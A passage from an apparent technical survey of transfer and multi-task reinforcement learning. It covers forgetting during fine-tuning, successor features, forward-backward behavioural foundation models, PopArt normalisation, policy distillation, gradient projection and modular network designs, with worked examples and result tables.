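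Early results depended a lot on the domain. *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2020) pretrained an encoder on demonstrations from four environments in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies such as walkers and pendulums. With its weights frozen, the encoder supported efficient learning in three kinds of environment it had not been trained on, after only 20,000 updates. The same approach did less well on Atari, where an encoder trained on eight games together was worse than single-game encoders on three of them.

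A stronger test than comparing pretrained encoders with each other is to compare them with a good encoder trained from scratch. *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (Hansen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) trained a small convolutional network from scratch with data augmentation, which shows the network slightly altered copies of each image. This baseline was competitive with several well-known frozen encoders pretrained on large image and video datasets. The paper attributes this to the difference between the pretraining images and the robot tasks, and reports that fine-tuning the encoders helped. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for agents that learn a model of the dynamics. In its tests, pretrained encoders neither reduced the data the agents needed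 nor helped them generalise to unfamiliar conditions.

The earlier gains therefore came partly from comparison with weak baselines. Pretraining can still help, but its benefit depends on what the encoder learns to predict. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* pretrained the same large image network with different objectives on 10 million transitions from 50 Atari games. Objectives that taught it general features, such as which objects are present and how a scene changes over time, improved generalisation across different environments.

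### Why fine-tuning destroys useful behaviour

During fine-tuning, a reinforcement learning agent trains only on the states it currently reaches, whereas an image recognition model draws examples from the whole new dataset from the start. Wołczyk and colleagues divide the states of the target task into CLOSE, which the agent reaches easily from the start, and FAR, which it can reach only by first getting through CLOSE. Suppose pretraining has taught the agent to act well in FAR. At first, fine-tuning takes place almost entirely in CLOSE. Because the agent uses the same weights in both regions, these updates also change its behaviour in FAR, and no data from FAR corrects the damage. The agent may therefore lose its pretrained skill before it reaches FAR.

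They show this with a small example. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to carry it home. It observes −c on the way out and c on the way back. Its probability of moving right rises with w·o + b, where o is the observation and w and b are the agent's only weights. Pretraining covers only the walk home, so the agent learns to go left. Fine-tuning starts at home, where it must go right.

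A training step that raises the score on the way out by 1 also changes the score on the way back by (1 − c²)/(1 + c²). If c = 1, the change is zero and the agent keeps its old skill. If c = 0.1, the change is 0.98, so each training step that helps the agent reach the apple undoes nearly as much of its skill at returning. This happens because the two observations are so similar that training mostly adjusts b, which affects both directions equally. In experiments, Wołczyk and colleagues found more forgetting when c was small. They also found more when the apple was further away, because the agent then took longer to reach the part it already knew.

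The same thing happened in three much larger tests:

- In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent first learned the part of the game from Room 7 onwards, then had to play from the beginning. Its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably before it got there, at about 20 million steps, and never fully recovered.
- A simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. It had already learned the last two stages. Fine-tuning was no better than training from scratch. After 100,000 steps the policy still favoured some of the correct actions for the last stage, but its success rate there was already zero.
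- In NetHack, the agent had learned by imitating a rule-based program, AutoAscend, from 115 billion recorded transitions. It had some skill everywhere, but small errors added up, so it rarely left the first level. Fine-tuning on that level made its overall score worse, and the score did not recover.

NetHack is a useful case because the source and target tasks were the same game. A network that imitates an expert imperfectly can visit states so different from the expert's that fine-tuning erases what it knows about the states it does not visit. Using a bigger network did not solve this problem in the tests.

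### Four remedies

Wołczyk and colleagues tried four standard ways to limit forgetting:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ* − θᵢ)², where θᵢ* is a weight before fine-tuning, θᵢ is its current value, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old behaviour depends on it.
- Behavioural cloning stores states from pretraining and penalises the policy for choosing differently in them from the pretrained policy.
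- Kickstarting applies the same kind of penalty, but in the states that the agent visits during fine-tuning.
- Episodic memory mixes recorded experience from the source into the new training data.

The best method depended on where the pretrained policy performed well. In NetHack it was reasonable everywhere, and kickstarting worked best, raising the score from about 5,000 to over 10,000. This was a record for neural networks playing the single character type used. In Montezuma's Revenge and the robot sequence, the pretrained policy had never learned the early stages, and kickstarting failed because it made the agent imitate that policy even there. Behavioural cloning worked best in both, since it preserved the later skills while letting the agent learn the earlier ones. With it, the robot completed all four stages 80% of the time.

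Cloning also worked better on the NetHack levels that contain box-pushing puzzles called Sokoban, which give no immediate reward but unlock valuable equipment. Agents lost the ability to solve these puzzles under ordinary fine-tuning. Kickstarting had difficulty preserving it because the agent did not encounter these levels early in fine-tuning, whereas cloning kept training the agent on the expert's solutions.

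EWC beat ordinary fine-tuning in most of these tests, but other remedies consistently beat EWC. Episodic memory did well on the robot sequence, though it works only with algorithms that can learn from old data. All four remedies can slow learning if the old behaviour they preserve was poor.

### Adding ten tasks to a 70-task model

Wołczyk and colleagues considered forgetting only where it hurt the target task. An agent that already performs many tasks also needs to retain its ability to perform them as it learns new ones. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention*, using TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned world model. They took a version trained on 70 tasks (45 from Meta-World and 25 from the DeepMind Control Suite) and adapted it to ten new tasks at once, without letting it practise the old ones.

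TD-MPC2 represents each task by a learned vector. A new task has no such vector, so the agent first takes 500 random actions in it and checks which existing vectors best predict what happened. It chooses one vector for the dynamics and another for rewards and actions. For unlocking a door, for example, it used the dynamics vector from lifting an object out of a hole and, in two of three runs, the other vector from closing a window. Shen and colleagues call the agent's performance at this point zero-shot, although it has already used experience from the new task. Its score was about 10, compared with about 73 after fine-tuning.

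Fine-tuning then has two safeguards. First, the method stores 400 transitions from the best runs on each old task and penalises any change on them in the encoder's output, the predicted dynamics and rewards, the critic or the policy. Second, it factorises each weight matrix W as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ sets how strongly W uses each one. It freezes U and V and replaces Σ with a trainable matrix that can recombine the directions.

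The share of old performance that survived differed greatly between methods:

| Method | Old performance retained |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35% |
| Replaying old experience | 42% |
| EWC | 86% |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 94% |

Replay let the agent learn the new tasks well but did little to protect the old ones. Shen and colleagues think this is because the critic still had to estimate the value of actions missing from the stored data, and errors in those estimates spread to the policy. EWC protected the old tasks but learned little on the new ones, because it penalises changes to important weights even when those changes would not alter old behaviour. Penalising changes in the outputs leaves the weights freer to change, which may also be why cloning beat EWC in the experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues.

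Removing the penalty on outputs cut the average score on old tasks from 43 to 17, so the penalty clearly matters. Removing the matrix factorisation cut it to 28, which is harder to explain because the trainable part of a square matrix can represent anything the original could, even with the directions frozen. The evidence that choosing old vectors helps on new tasks is weaker. Without it the score was 67 instead of 73, a difference about as large as the variation between the three runs. The starting agent was also fairly weak, so the 94% retention is relative to a modest score.

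### Specialised copies

If there is enough storage, a general policy can be copied several times and each copy fine-tuned on a different group of tasks, so that no single network has to keep every skill. *Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to divide a limited training budget among such copies. The tasks differ only in their context, such as the physical parameters of a pole balanced on a cart, and a task counts as covered if at least one copy performs well enough on it.

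Splitting the training budget equally among the copies is wasteful, because some improve quickly while others stop improving or get worse. The method therefore trains every copy briefly and tests it on all the tasks. It then fits a curve of the form L ± Be^(−dy) to each copy's results on each task, where y is the training used so far and L, B and d are fitted numbers. An optimiser uses these curves to find the split that should cover the most tasks. The method spends only part of the remaining budget according to that split, then tests the copies again and updates its predictions.

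In experiments on combinatorial optimisation, continuous control and language-model fine-tuning, this approach covered significantly more tasks than the baselines and came close to the best split in hindsight. Forgetting matters less because one copy can get worse at a task as long as another still covers it. However, the coverage score assumes that the best copy handles each task, and an agent that cannot observe the context would first have to find out which copy to use.

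## Transfer by separating dynamics from reward

Often the world stays the same and only the goal changes, as when a warehouse robot fetches different goods each day in the same building. This makes the critic out of date, and correcting it by fine-tuning requires more training. Planning with a learned dynamics model avoids the retraining, but Wulfmeier and colleagues note that the agent must run the model many times to choose one action, and that errors accumulate as it does so. The methods below instead store long-term predictions that the agent can combine with any new reward.

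### Successor features

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, r = φ · w. The vector φ describes what happened in that step, such as which objects the agent picked up, and w sets how much each feature counts towards the reward. All tasks share φ and the dynamics, so they differ only in w. One of the paper's examples is a producer whose goods stay the same while their prices change.

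Let φ₁, φ₂, … be the features at successive steps. If the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π, its return is φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …. The weights are the same at every step, so they can be taken out of the sum:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w, where ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …].

The entries of ψ are the successor features of π. Each is the expected discounted sum of one feature when the agent follows π. They depend on the dynamics and the policy but not on w. They obey the same recursion as Q, with φ in place of the reward, so ordinary value-learning algorithms can learn them.

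On a new task, the agent only has to find the new w, which it can estimate by regression from the rewards it observes. Multiplying the old ψ by the new w then gives the value of the old policy on the new task, with no retraining.

### Generalised policy improvement

Generalised policy improvement (GPI) lets an agent with several stored policies choose among them afresh in every state of a new task, instead of following the single best one throughout. For each action and each stored policy, the agent works out the value of taking that action and following that policy afterwards. It then takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy in every state, provided the values are exact. If the values are off by up to ε, the resulting policy's value can fall below that of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1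 − γ).

In this invented example, φ counts apples and berries, and rewards are not discounted. In the morning, a robot can pick 6 apples, pick 2 berries or walk to a wood. If it stayed, it can pick 2 apples or 6 berries in the afternoon. If it went to the wood, it can pick 7 apples, pick 7 berries or rest. The robot has stored the best policy for w = (1, 0), where only apples earn reward, and the best for w = (0, 1), where only berries do. The first policy collects 8 apples and the second collects 8 berries.

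| Morning action | Day's counts if the apple policy follows | Day's counts if the berry policy follows | Best score, w = (1, 1) | Best score, w = (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick apples | (8, 0) | (6, 6) | 12 | −8 |
| Pick berries | (2, 2) | (0, 8) | 8 | −4 |
| Walk to the wood | (7, 0) | (0, 7) | 7 | −7 |

If apples and berries are worth 1 each, each stored policy earns 8. GPI picks apples in the morning and berries in the afternoon and earns 12, the highest possible total.

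If the fruit is contaminated and every piece gives a reward of −1, both stored policies earn −8. GPI does better, picking 2 berries in the morning and 2 apples in the afternoon to earn −4. The best plan is to walk to the wood and rest, which earns 0. GPI misses this plan because both stored policies would pick 7 pieces of fruit in the wood, so it assigns the walk a low value. Each GPI decision considers only one departure from a stored policy, and this plan needs two in a row.

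A second theorem limits how much GPI can lose. If the stored policies are optimal for the weights w₁, …, wₙ and Q* is the best possible value on the new task, then

Q*(s, a) − Q(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ · minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε).

- minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new weights to the nearest stored ones. In the fruit example it is 1 for (1, 1) and about 2.2 for (−1, −1).
- φₘₐₓ is the greatest length of the feature vector. It converts a difference in weights into the largest difference in reward that one step could produce.
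- ε is the error in the estimated values, whether it comes from ψ or from w.
- 2/(1 − γ) accounts for these differences adding up over all future steps.

This formalises the idea that an agent should do well on a task similar to one it has solved, but the guarantee is loose. With γ = 0.99, φₘₐₓ = 1 and weights of length 1, returns lie between −100 and 100. The agent's return on a new task at distance 0.1 from a stored one could still be 20 below optimal, and at distance 1 the bound allows a loss of 200, the full range of returns.

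Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 250 navigation tasks in a simulated four-room building, where the values of three classes of object changed from task to task. Its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, whose return was roughly double that of Q-learning from scratch. Agents that learned their features from the first 20 tasks also did well. In another test, a simulated arm trained on 4 target positions also improved on 8 others. However, the designers had built the test tasks into the features, which were the distances to all 12 targets.

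A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019), extended the guarantees to rewards that are not exact weighted sums of the features. It also showed that the rewards of other tasks can serve as the features. This removes some of the work of designing features, but someone still has to supply suitable tasks.

### Forward-backward representations

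Good features for this purpose are not obvious. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) gives the example of an agent moving on a plane. Its coordinates x and y describe its position completely, but a weighted sum of x and y can only reward going as far as possible in some direction, not stopping at a chosen point. On a ring of n positions, the sine and cosine of the agent's angle are enough for it to reach any position.

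Forward-backward (FB) representations, which *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) introduced, learn the features and the policies together. They start from the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ after action a in state s. Given M, the value of a policy for any reward is the sum of M(s, a, s′) r(s′) over all s′. Storing M in full is impractical, so two networks with d outputs each approximate it:

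M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′).

Here ρ(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the training data, and z is a vector of d numbers that selects a policy. Roughly, F describes where the agent is heading and B describes how a state can be reached. Putting this into the sum gives Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · zᵣ, where zᵣ is the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the data and represents the whole reward function with d numbers.

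The policy for z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. During pretraining, the algorithm samples many values of z and adjusts F and B until they satisfy the recursion for M on recorded transitions, which don't need to include rewards. Given a reward function, the agent computes zᵣ and runs the matching policy. If the factorisation were exact, this policy would be optimal for every possible reward. The agent can also set z to B(s) to reach a state s, or to the average of B over a recorded movement to imitate that movement. Researchers call such agents behavioural foundation models.

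The theory of shared features described earlier assumes that a few numbers can summarise one-step transitions. Touati and colleagues argue that this assumption fits physical systems poorly, since each state is almost the same as the last. Over longer periods, many differences between starting states fade, so a compact summary of M is more plausible.

### Zero-shot scores on simple bodies

Touati and colleagues compared FB with ten versions of successor features, each with a different way of learning φ, on 13 tasks in four simulated environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a quadruped. The agents pretrained on recorded data from three exploration algorithms, with ten runs per setting. The comparison measured performance against TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm, trained separately for each task on the same data with the rewards added.

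FB reached 81% of TD3's score on average, and 85% on the best of the three datasets. Features based on the Laplacian, which captures which states lie close together in time, came second with 74%. The other methods were inconsistent. The agents did no further training before the test, but in every environment except the maze they received the rewards of 10,000 sampled states, which gave them a lot of information about the task.

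The ranking is less consistent in later reruns. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, found that earlier papers reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks, so they reimplemented seven methods with shared settings where possible. FB came last on the quadruped, with 246 points against 462 for Laplacian features. On the walker, FB scored 400 and Laplacian features scored 228.

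Their own variant, one-step FB, learns F and B only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. It scored 645 on the quadruped and was at or near the top in 5 of 10 domains. It scored 3 on a task with a robot arm and a cube, while a method that learns distances between states scored 30. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that features trained to predict their own next values are also competitive, once a penalty stops them from all becoming alike. Features of this kind had performed unreliably in the 2022 comparison.

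### Humanoids

Exploration without a goal rarely produces useful data for a body as unstable as a humanoid's. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents Meta Motivo, which combines FB with about 29 hours of human motion capture that contains no actions or rewards. Another network learns to distinguish the agent's movements from the human ones, and the agent earns extra reward for movements that pass as human. The agent also collects its own experience in the simulator during pretraining.

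Tirinzoni and colleagues tested it on 45 reward functions, 50 target poses and 990 unseen motions. The table gives its scores as a percentage of the best specialist's scores. The specialist was trained separately on each task.

| Measure | 25 million weights | 288 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Return on reward tasks | 61 | 72 |
| Closeness to target pose | 69 | 84 |
| Success at reaching pose | 48 | 67 |
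| Success at tracking unseen motions | 88 | 89 |

Return may understate the quality of Meta Motivo's behaviour. Human raters judged that the smaller model solved the reward tasks about as often as the specialists, and they found its movements more human-like in 83% of cases. A planner with access to the true simulator got about 18% more reward, but it took at least 30 minutes per episode, while Meta Motivo took 12 seconds.

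In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. To prepare the policy for the real robot, they varied masses, friction and other properties in simulation and gave the policy a short history of observations. One network could then walk, dance, hold poses, follow simple reward functions and get up after being pulled over. The evidence from the real robot is mostly qualitative. In simulation, the deployable version scored 26% lower on reward tasks than an idealised version with full information and fixed physics, but only 2% lower on tracking.

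### Changed dynamics

F predicts the future under particular dynamics, so its predictions become wrong when those dynamics change. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore defines a behavioural foundation model for a single dynamical system.

Pretraining on several kinds of dynamics does not solve this by itself. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, show that FB then averages over the possible futures. If a door is on the left in some layouts and on the right in others, the averaged policy may suit neither. In two navigation environments, FB did no better than a random agent. They compared it with a version that receives a one-hot label for each environment and one that infers the dynamics from a short stretch of experience:

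| Method | Maze, training layouts | Maze, new layouts | Ant robot, training winds | Ant robot, new winds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 |
| FB with label | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 |
| FB with inferred dynamics | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 |

The labelled agent fails in new environments for the same reason as the agent at door 7 in the ten-door example. An agent that infers the dynamics does much better, but it needs experience of the new environment, as meta-learning with memory does.

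Another remedy is to search for a better z without changing the weights. Li and colleagues' robot, carrying an extra 4 kg on its torso, lost its balance on one leg within 5 seconds. After a search using trials in a simulator, it stood for more than 15 seconds.

### Rewards outside the span

Suppose the wood in the fruit example also has mushrooms, and only mushrooms earn reward. No weighting of apples and berries can express this reward, so the best fit is w = (0, 0) and every action looks equally good.

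FB has the same limitation, though less visibly. With d outputs, it guarantees optimal policies only for rewards that are weighted sums of the outputs of B. Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is infinite for a robot with continuous movements. For any smaller d, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in the estimated values. The proof does not show that such rewards are common, and the benchmark scores suggest that FB can handle many useful rewards. Sparse rewards look harder. Li and colleagues attribute part of the 26% drop to them, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that they explain one-step FB's weak results on reaching goals.

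FB may also fail to learn the best representation that its size allows, because F depends on the policies and the policies depend on F. In a problem with only three states, Zheng and colleagues measured an error of about 0.04 in FB's successor measure after 100,000 training steps. Their one-step variant of FB fitted its own, easier target almost exactly.

### Dependence on the exploration data

Pretraining without rewards still needs data that cover what the later tasks require. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) found that, on poor datasets, these methods overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. Making the estimates more cautious improved performance on those datasets and did not reduce it on large, varied ones.

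Broad data coverage alone may not be enough when the body is hard to control. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a version of FB on all 30 million transitions that their humanoid agent had collected, without letting it collect any of its own, and it did substantially worse than that agent. Meta Motivo performs poorly on movements far from its motion-capture data, such as those on the ground, and it cannot handle objects.

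Computing zᵣ also requires knowing the reward for enough recorded states. This is easy if the reward is a formula, but Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that it is impossible if the reward comes from, say, a user's live reactions. The agent must then act to discover what is rewarded. They use the pretrained model itself to explore, and treat the problem much like a choice between slot machines, in which the agent must balance trying unfamiliar policies against using those that have worked well so far.

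## Interference in multi-task training and the methods against it

An agent that trains on several tasks at once often learns more slowly than separate agents would, or ends up worse at the individual tasks, even though it should learn faster because it doesn't have to relearn what the tasks share for each one. Researchers call this interference. Updates for one task change weights that another task relies on, as in forgetting during fine-tuning, but here the agent trains on the tasks at the same time.

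Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, name two causes. Tasks with large rewards can dominate training, and the gradients of different tasks can push the shared weights in opposing directions. (A task's gradient is the change to the weights that would improve that task fastest.)

### Large rewards

The simplest way to train on several tasks is to minimise the sum of their losses, which measure the network's errors. If returns are in the thousands in one game and in the tens in another, errors in the value estimates will be roughly a hundred times larger in the first game, so that game will determine nearly all of each update.

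Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) argue in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that the size of a task's updates depends on how large its rewards are, how often they come and how good the agent already is. The last factor makes the imbalance between tasks hard to correct in advance, because the agent's returns grow as it improves at a game, and that game then takes a larger share of the updates.

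The effect can be even stronger in the lower layers of a value network, which the tasks usually share. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that doubling the returns doubles both the errors and the output weights needed to fit the returns. Updates to the lower layers depend on the product of the errors and these weights, so they quadruple.

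DQN dealt with differences in reward scale between Atari games by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but an agent trained with clipping receives a reward of 1. It therefore learns to score often, which may require different behaviour from scoring highly. Clipping also leaves a large imbalance between games that give one reward per episode and games that give hundreds.

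### PopArt

PopArt normalises the returns themselves. Its name comes from "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The multi-task version works as follows:

1. For each task, keep a running average μ of the return and a running average ν of its square. The standard deviation is then σ = √(ν − μ²).
2. Let the network predict a normalised value n for each task. The actual value estimate is σn + μ.
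3. Train n towards (G − μ)/σ, where G is the observed return, and use the same normalised error to update the policy.
4. Whenever μ and σ change to μ′ and σ′, change the output layer's weights w and bias b to w′ = σw/σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.

The last step keeps the value estimates stable. For example, if μ = 50, σ = 10 and n = 0.5, the estimate is 55. If new data raise μ to 70 and σ to 20, the same n gives an estimate of 80, although the agent has learned nothing new about this state. The correction changes n to −0.75, which keeps the estimate at 55.

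Hessel and colleagues added PopArt to IMPALA and trained one network on 57 Atari games, then another on 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments. The policy received no task label. In the table, a random agent scores 0 and a human player scores 100.

| Benchmark | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, clipped rewards (median) | 59.7 | 110.7 |
| Atari, original rewards (median) | 0.3 | 107.0 |
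| DeepMind Lab (mean, each task capped at 100) | 60.6 | 73.5 |

With the original rewards, plain IMPALA learned essentially nothing on at least half the games. The reason is clear from PopArt's statistics, in which μ exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling. PopArt also gives each task its own value output, which adds capacity, so Hessel and colleagues tested separate outputs without normalisation. That version did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, which is good evidence that normalisation produced the gain.

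The Atari agent used about 11.4 billion frames, the same total as 57 separate DQN agents, but this counts only one of the 24 copies that the tuning procedure trained in parallel. PopArt changes only the size of each task's updates, so two tasks' updates can still point in opposite directions.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a network to imitate one or more other networks. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic*, trained a separate DQN expert on each of eight Atari games, then trained a single student network to imitate all eight experts.

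Copying the experts' Q-values directly worked poorly because the values' scales differed widely between games. Actor-Mimic therefore turns each expert's Q-values into action probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best action. The student learns to match these probabilities, so every game has targets between 0 and 1. The targets also come from a fixed expert, unlike an ordinary critic's targets, which depend partly on its own changing estimates.

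The student chooses the actions during this training, and the experts provide the targets for the states it reaches, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. In the paper's analysis, the student's shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the episode, but it grows with the square of the length if only the experts choose the actions.

The student had the same architecture as each expert and trained on 25 million frames per game, compared with up to 50 million for the experts. Its average score was 127% of the expert's in Breakout and 94% in Boxing, but only 59% in Crazy Climber and 28% in Seaquest. In Atlantis its average was 288% of the expert's, mainly because the expert was erratic, while its best score was 108% of the expert's best. These results are averages over only two students, and training the experts first uses much of the data that joint training was meant to save.

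Distral trains the teachers and the student together. Each task i has its own policy πᵢ, and a shared policy π₀ learns what the task policies have in common. In place of the ordinary reward r, each task policy maximises the discounted sum of

r − c₁ log(πᵢ(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) − c₂ log πᵢ(a|s).

The c₁ term penalises a task policy for departing from the shared one. If several tasks require walking through the same corridor, the shared policy can learn to do so and encourage it in the other tasks. The c₂ term rewards randomness. Without it, an easy task could shape the shared policy before the agent found any reward in the harder tasks, and all the policies might settle on the easy task's solution and stop exploring.

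In 3D environments, Distral learned faster and reached higher final performance than multi-task versions of A3C, a standard actor-critic algorithm. It was also less sensitive to its settings. Teh and colleagues suggest that keeping policies similar is more stable than forcing tasks to share weights, because similar weights don't always produce similar behaviour. Distral does, however, need a separate set of weights for every task in addition to the shared policy.

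### Gradient projection

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, address opposing gradients directly. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, meaning that a small step to improve one task makes the other worse. The method, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each task separately.
2. For each task i, go through the other tasks in random order. If gᵢ conflicts with gⱼ, replace gᵢ with gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ/‖gⱼ‖²)gⱼ. This removes the part of gᵢ that opposes gⱼ.
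3. Add up the modified gradients and update the network.

Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients for two tasks are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. Projecting g₁ gives (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5), and projecting g₂ gives (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1). For a small step, each task's improvement is roughly proportional to the dot product of the step with that task's original gradient.

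| Method | Update | Improvement on task 1 | Improvement on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 |

PCGrad seems to help task 1 without hurting task 2, but its step is about 58% longer than the plain sum's. When both steps are scaled to length 1, PCGrad improves the tasks by about 0.32 and 0.63, for a total of 0.95, slightly less than the plain sum's 1. For small steps of a given length, no direction improves the total more than the plain sum, so PCGrad's advantage must have another source.

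Yu and colleagues agree that conflict between task gradients is not harmful by itself. They expect it to hurt training when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface is strongly curved. A step then mostly follows the larger gradient, and because of the curvature, the task with that gradient improves less and the other task worsens more than expected from the gradients.

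They prove that under these conditions one large enough PCGrad step gives a lower total loss than an ordinary step. The guarantee does not apply to the example above, where the gradients are at 135 degrees and one is 1.4 times as long as the other. At that angle, the theorem requires a ratio of at least 2.4. Another theorem shows that PCGrad can stop too early, because two exactly opposite gradients cancel even if one is much longer.

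In the first experiments, PCGrad with soft actor-critic solved all ten MT10 tasks and about 70% of the MT50 tasks, while an ordinary shared network learned fewer than half of the tasks in either set. Agents trained separately on each task matched PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50.

The explanation of why PCGrad works has been less well supported than its scores. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which introduced a rival method called CAGrad, notes that PCGrad depends heavily on projecting gradients in random order. This suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be the right approach.

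### Partly separate networks

Using different weights for different tasks can also reduce interference. The simplest design shares every layer except the output layer, so each task has its own "head". Three other designs learn during training how much the tasks should share.

Soft modularisation, which Ruihan Yang and colleagues proposed in 2020, divides each layer into several modules. A second network takes the state and the task label as input and sets the strength of every connection between modules in neighbouring layers. Two tasks might share a module for moving the gripper but use different ones for grasping and pushing. The routing is "soft" because every connection can stay partly active, so it can be trained with ordinary gradients.

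PaCo (parameter-compositional learning), from Lingfeng Sun and colleagues in 2022, combines complete sets of weights. It stores K shared sets, φ₁ to φ_K, and builds the network for task i as

θᵢ = wᵢ₁φ₁ + wᵢ₂φ₂ + … + wᵢ_Kφ_K.

The few numbers wᵢ belong only to task i. They also control interference, because task i's gradient for each shared set is multiplied by the matching number. If wᵢ₂ is zero, task i neither uses nor changes φ₂.

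MOORE (mixture of orthogonal experts), from Ahmed Hendawy and colleagues, passes each state through several expert networks and combines their outputs using weights specific to each task. Experts trained this way can become copies of one another, so MOORE makes their outputs orthogonal, or at right angles, which forces each expert to contribute something the others don't. For example, if two experts output (1, 0) and (1, 1), MOORE subtracts the overlap and changes the second output to (0, 1).

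Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, compared these designs with gradient methods. They rebuilt Meta-World in a faster simulator, changed the robot arm and adjusted the rewards, so their scores can't be compared with earlier ones. They trained each method with PPO for a billion frames, with ten runs per method. The table shows success on MT50.

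| Method | Success, % | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shared network | 63.3 | 60.9–65.4 |
| Separate heads | 74.0 | 71.5–76.6 |
| PCGrad | 59.7 | 55.5–64.1 |
| CAGrad | 67.7 | 64.8–70.5 |
| FAMO (adjusts task weights during training) | 74.5 | 73.3–75.8 |
| Soft modularisation | 67.7 | 65.1–69.9 |
| PaCo | 70.5 | 67.0–73.3 |
| MOORE, one head | 66.3 | 64.6–68.3 |
| MOORE, separate heads | 79.5 | 77.4–82.2 |

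MOORE with separate heads did best, scoring 16 points above the plain network. But separate heads alone gained 11 points, and MOORE with one head gained only 3. On MT10, none of the three designs beat the plain network. Whether such designs beat a plain network of equal size is a separate question.

On 20 types of obstacle course for a four-legged robot, specialising parts of the network by task often reduced performance. Separate heads reduced average progress through the easy courses from 80% to 73%, and soft modularisation reduced it to 69%. PaCo was the main exception, raising progress on the hard courses from 55% to 59%. Joshi and colleagues suggest that these tasks are too similar to benefit from specialised parts.

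### Kurin and colleagues' rerun

PCGrad and related optimisers need a separate gradient for every task. This takes more computation than adding the losses with equal weights ("unitary scalarization"), which needs only one backward pass through the network, however many tasks there are. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) tested whether the extra computation was worthwhile.

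Their Meta-World experiments used soft actor-critic, with one actor and one critic shared by all the tasks. They made three changes to an existing implementation:

- They enlarged the replay buffer, which stores past experience for training, to 4 million transitions. It was the most stable of the three sizes they tried.
- They penalised large weights in the actor, a standard technique called L2 regularisation, and tuned the strength of the penalty for each optimiser.
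- They stored raw rewards and divided them by the task's standard deviation only when sampling them for training. The earlier code normalised rewards before storing them, using an average that kept changing, so nearly identical transitions could end up in the buffer with very different rewards.

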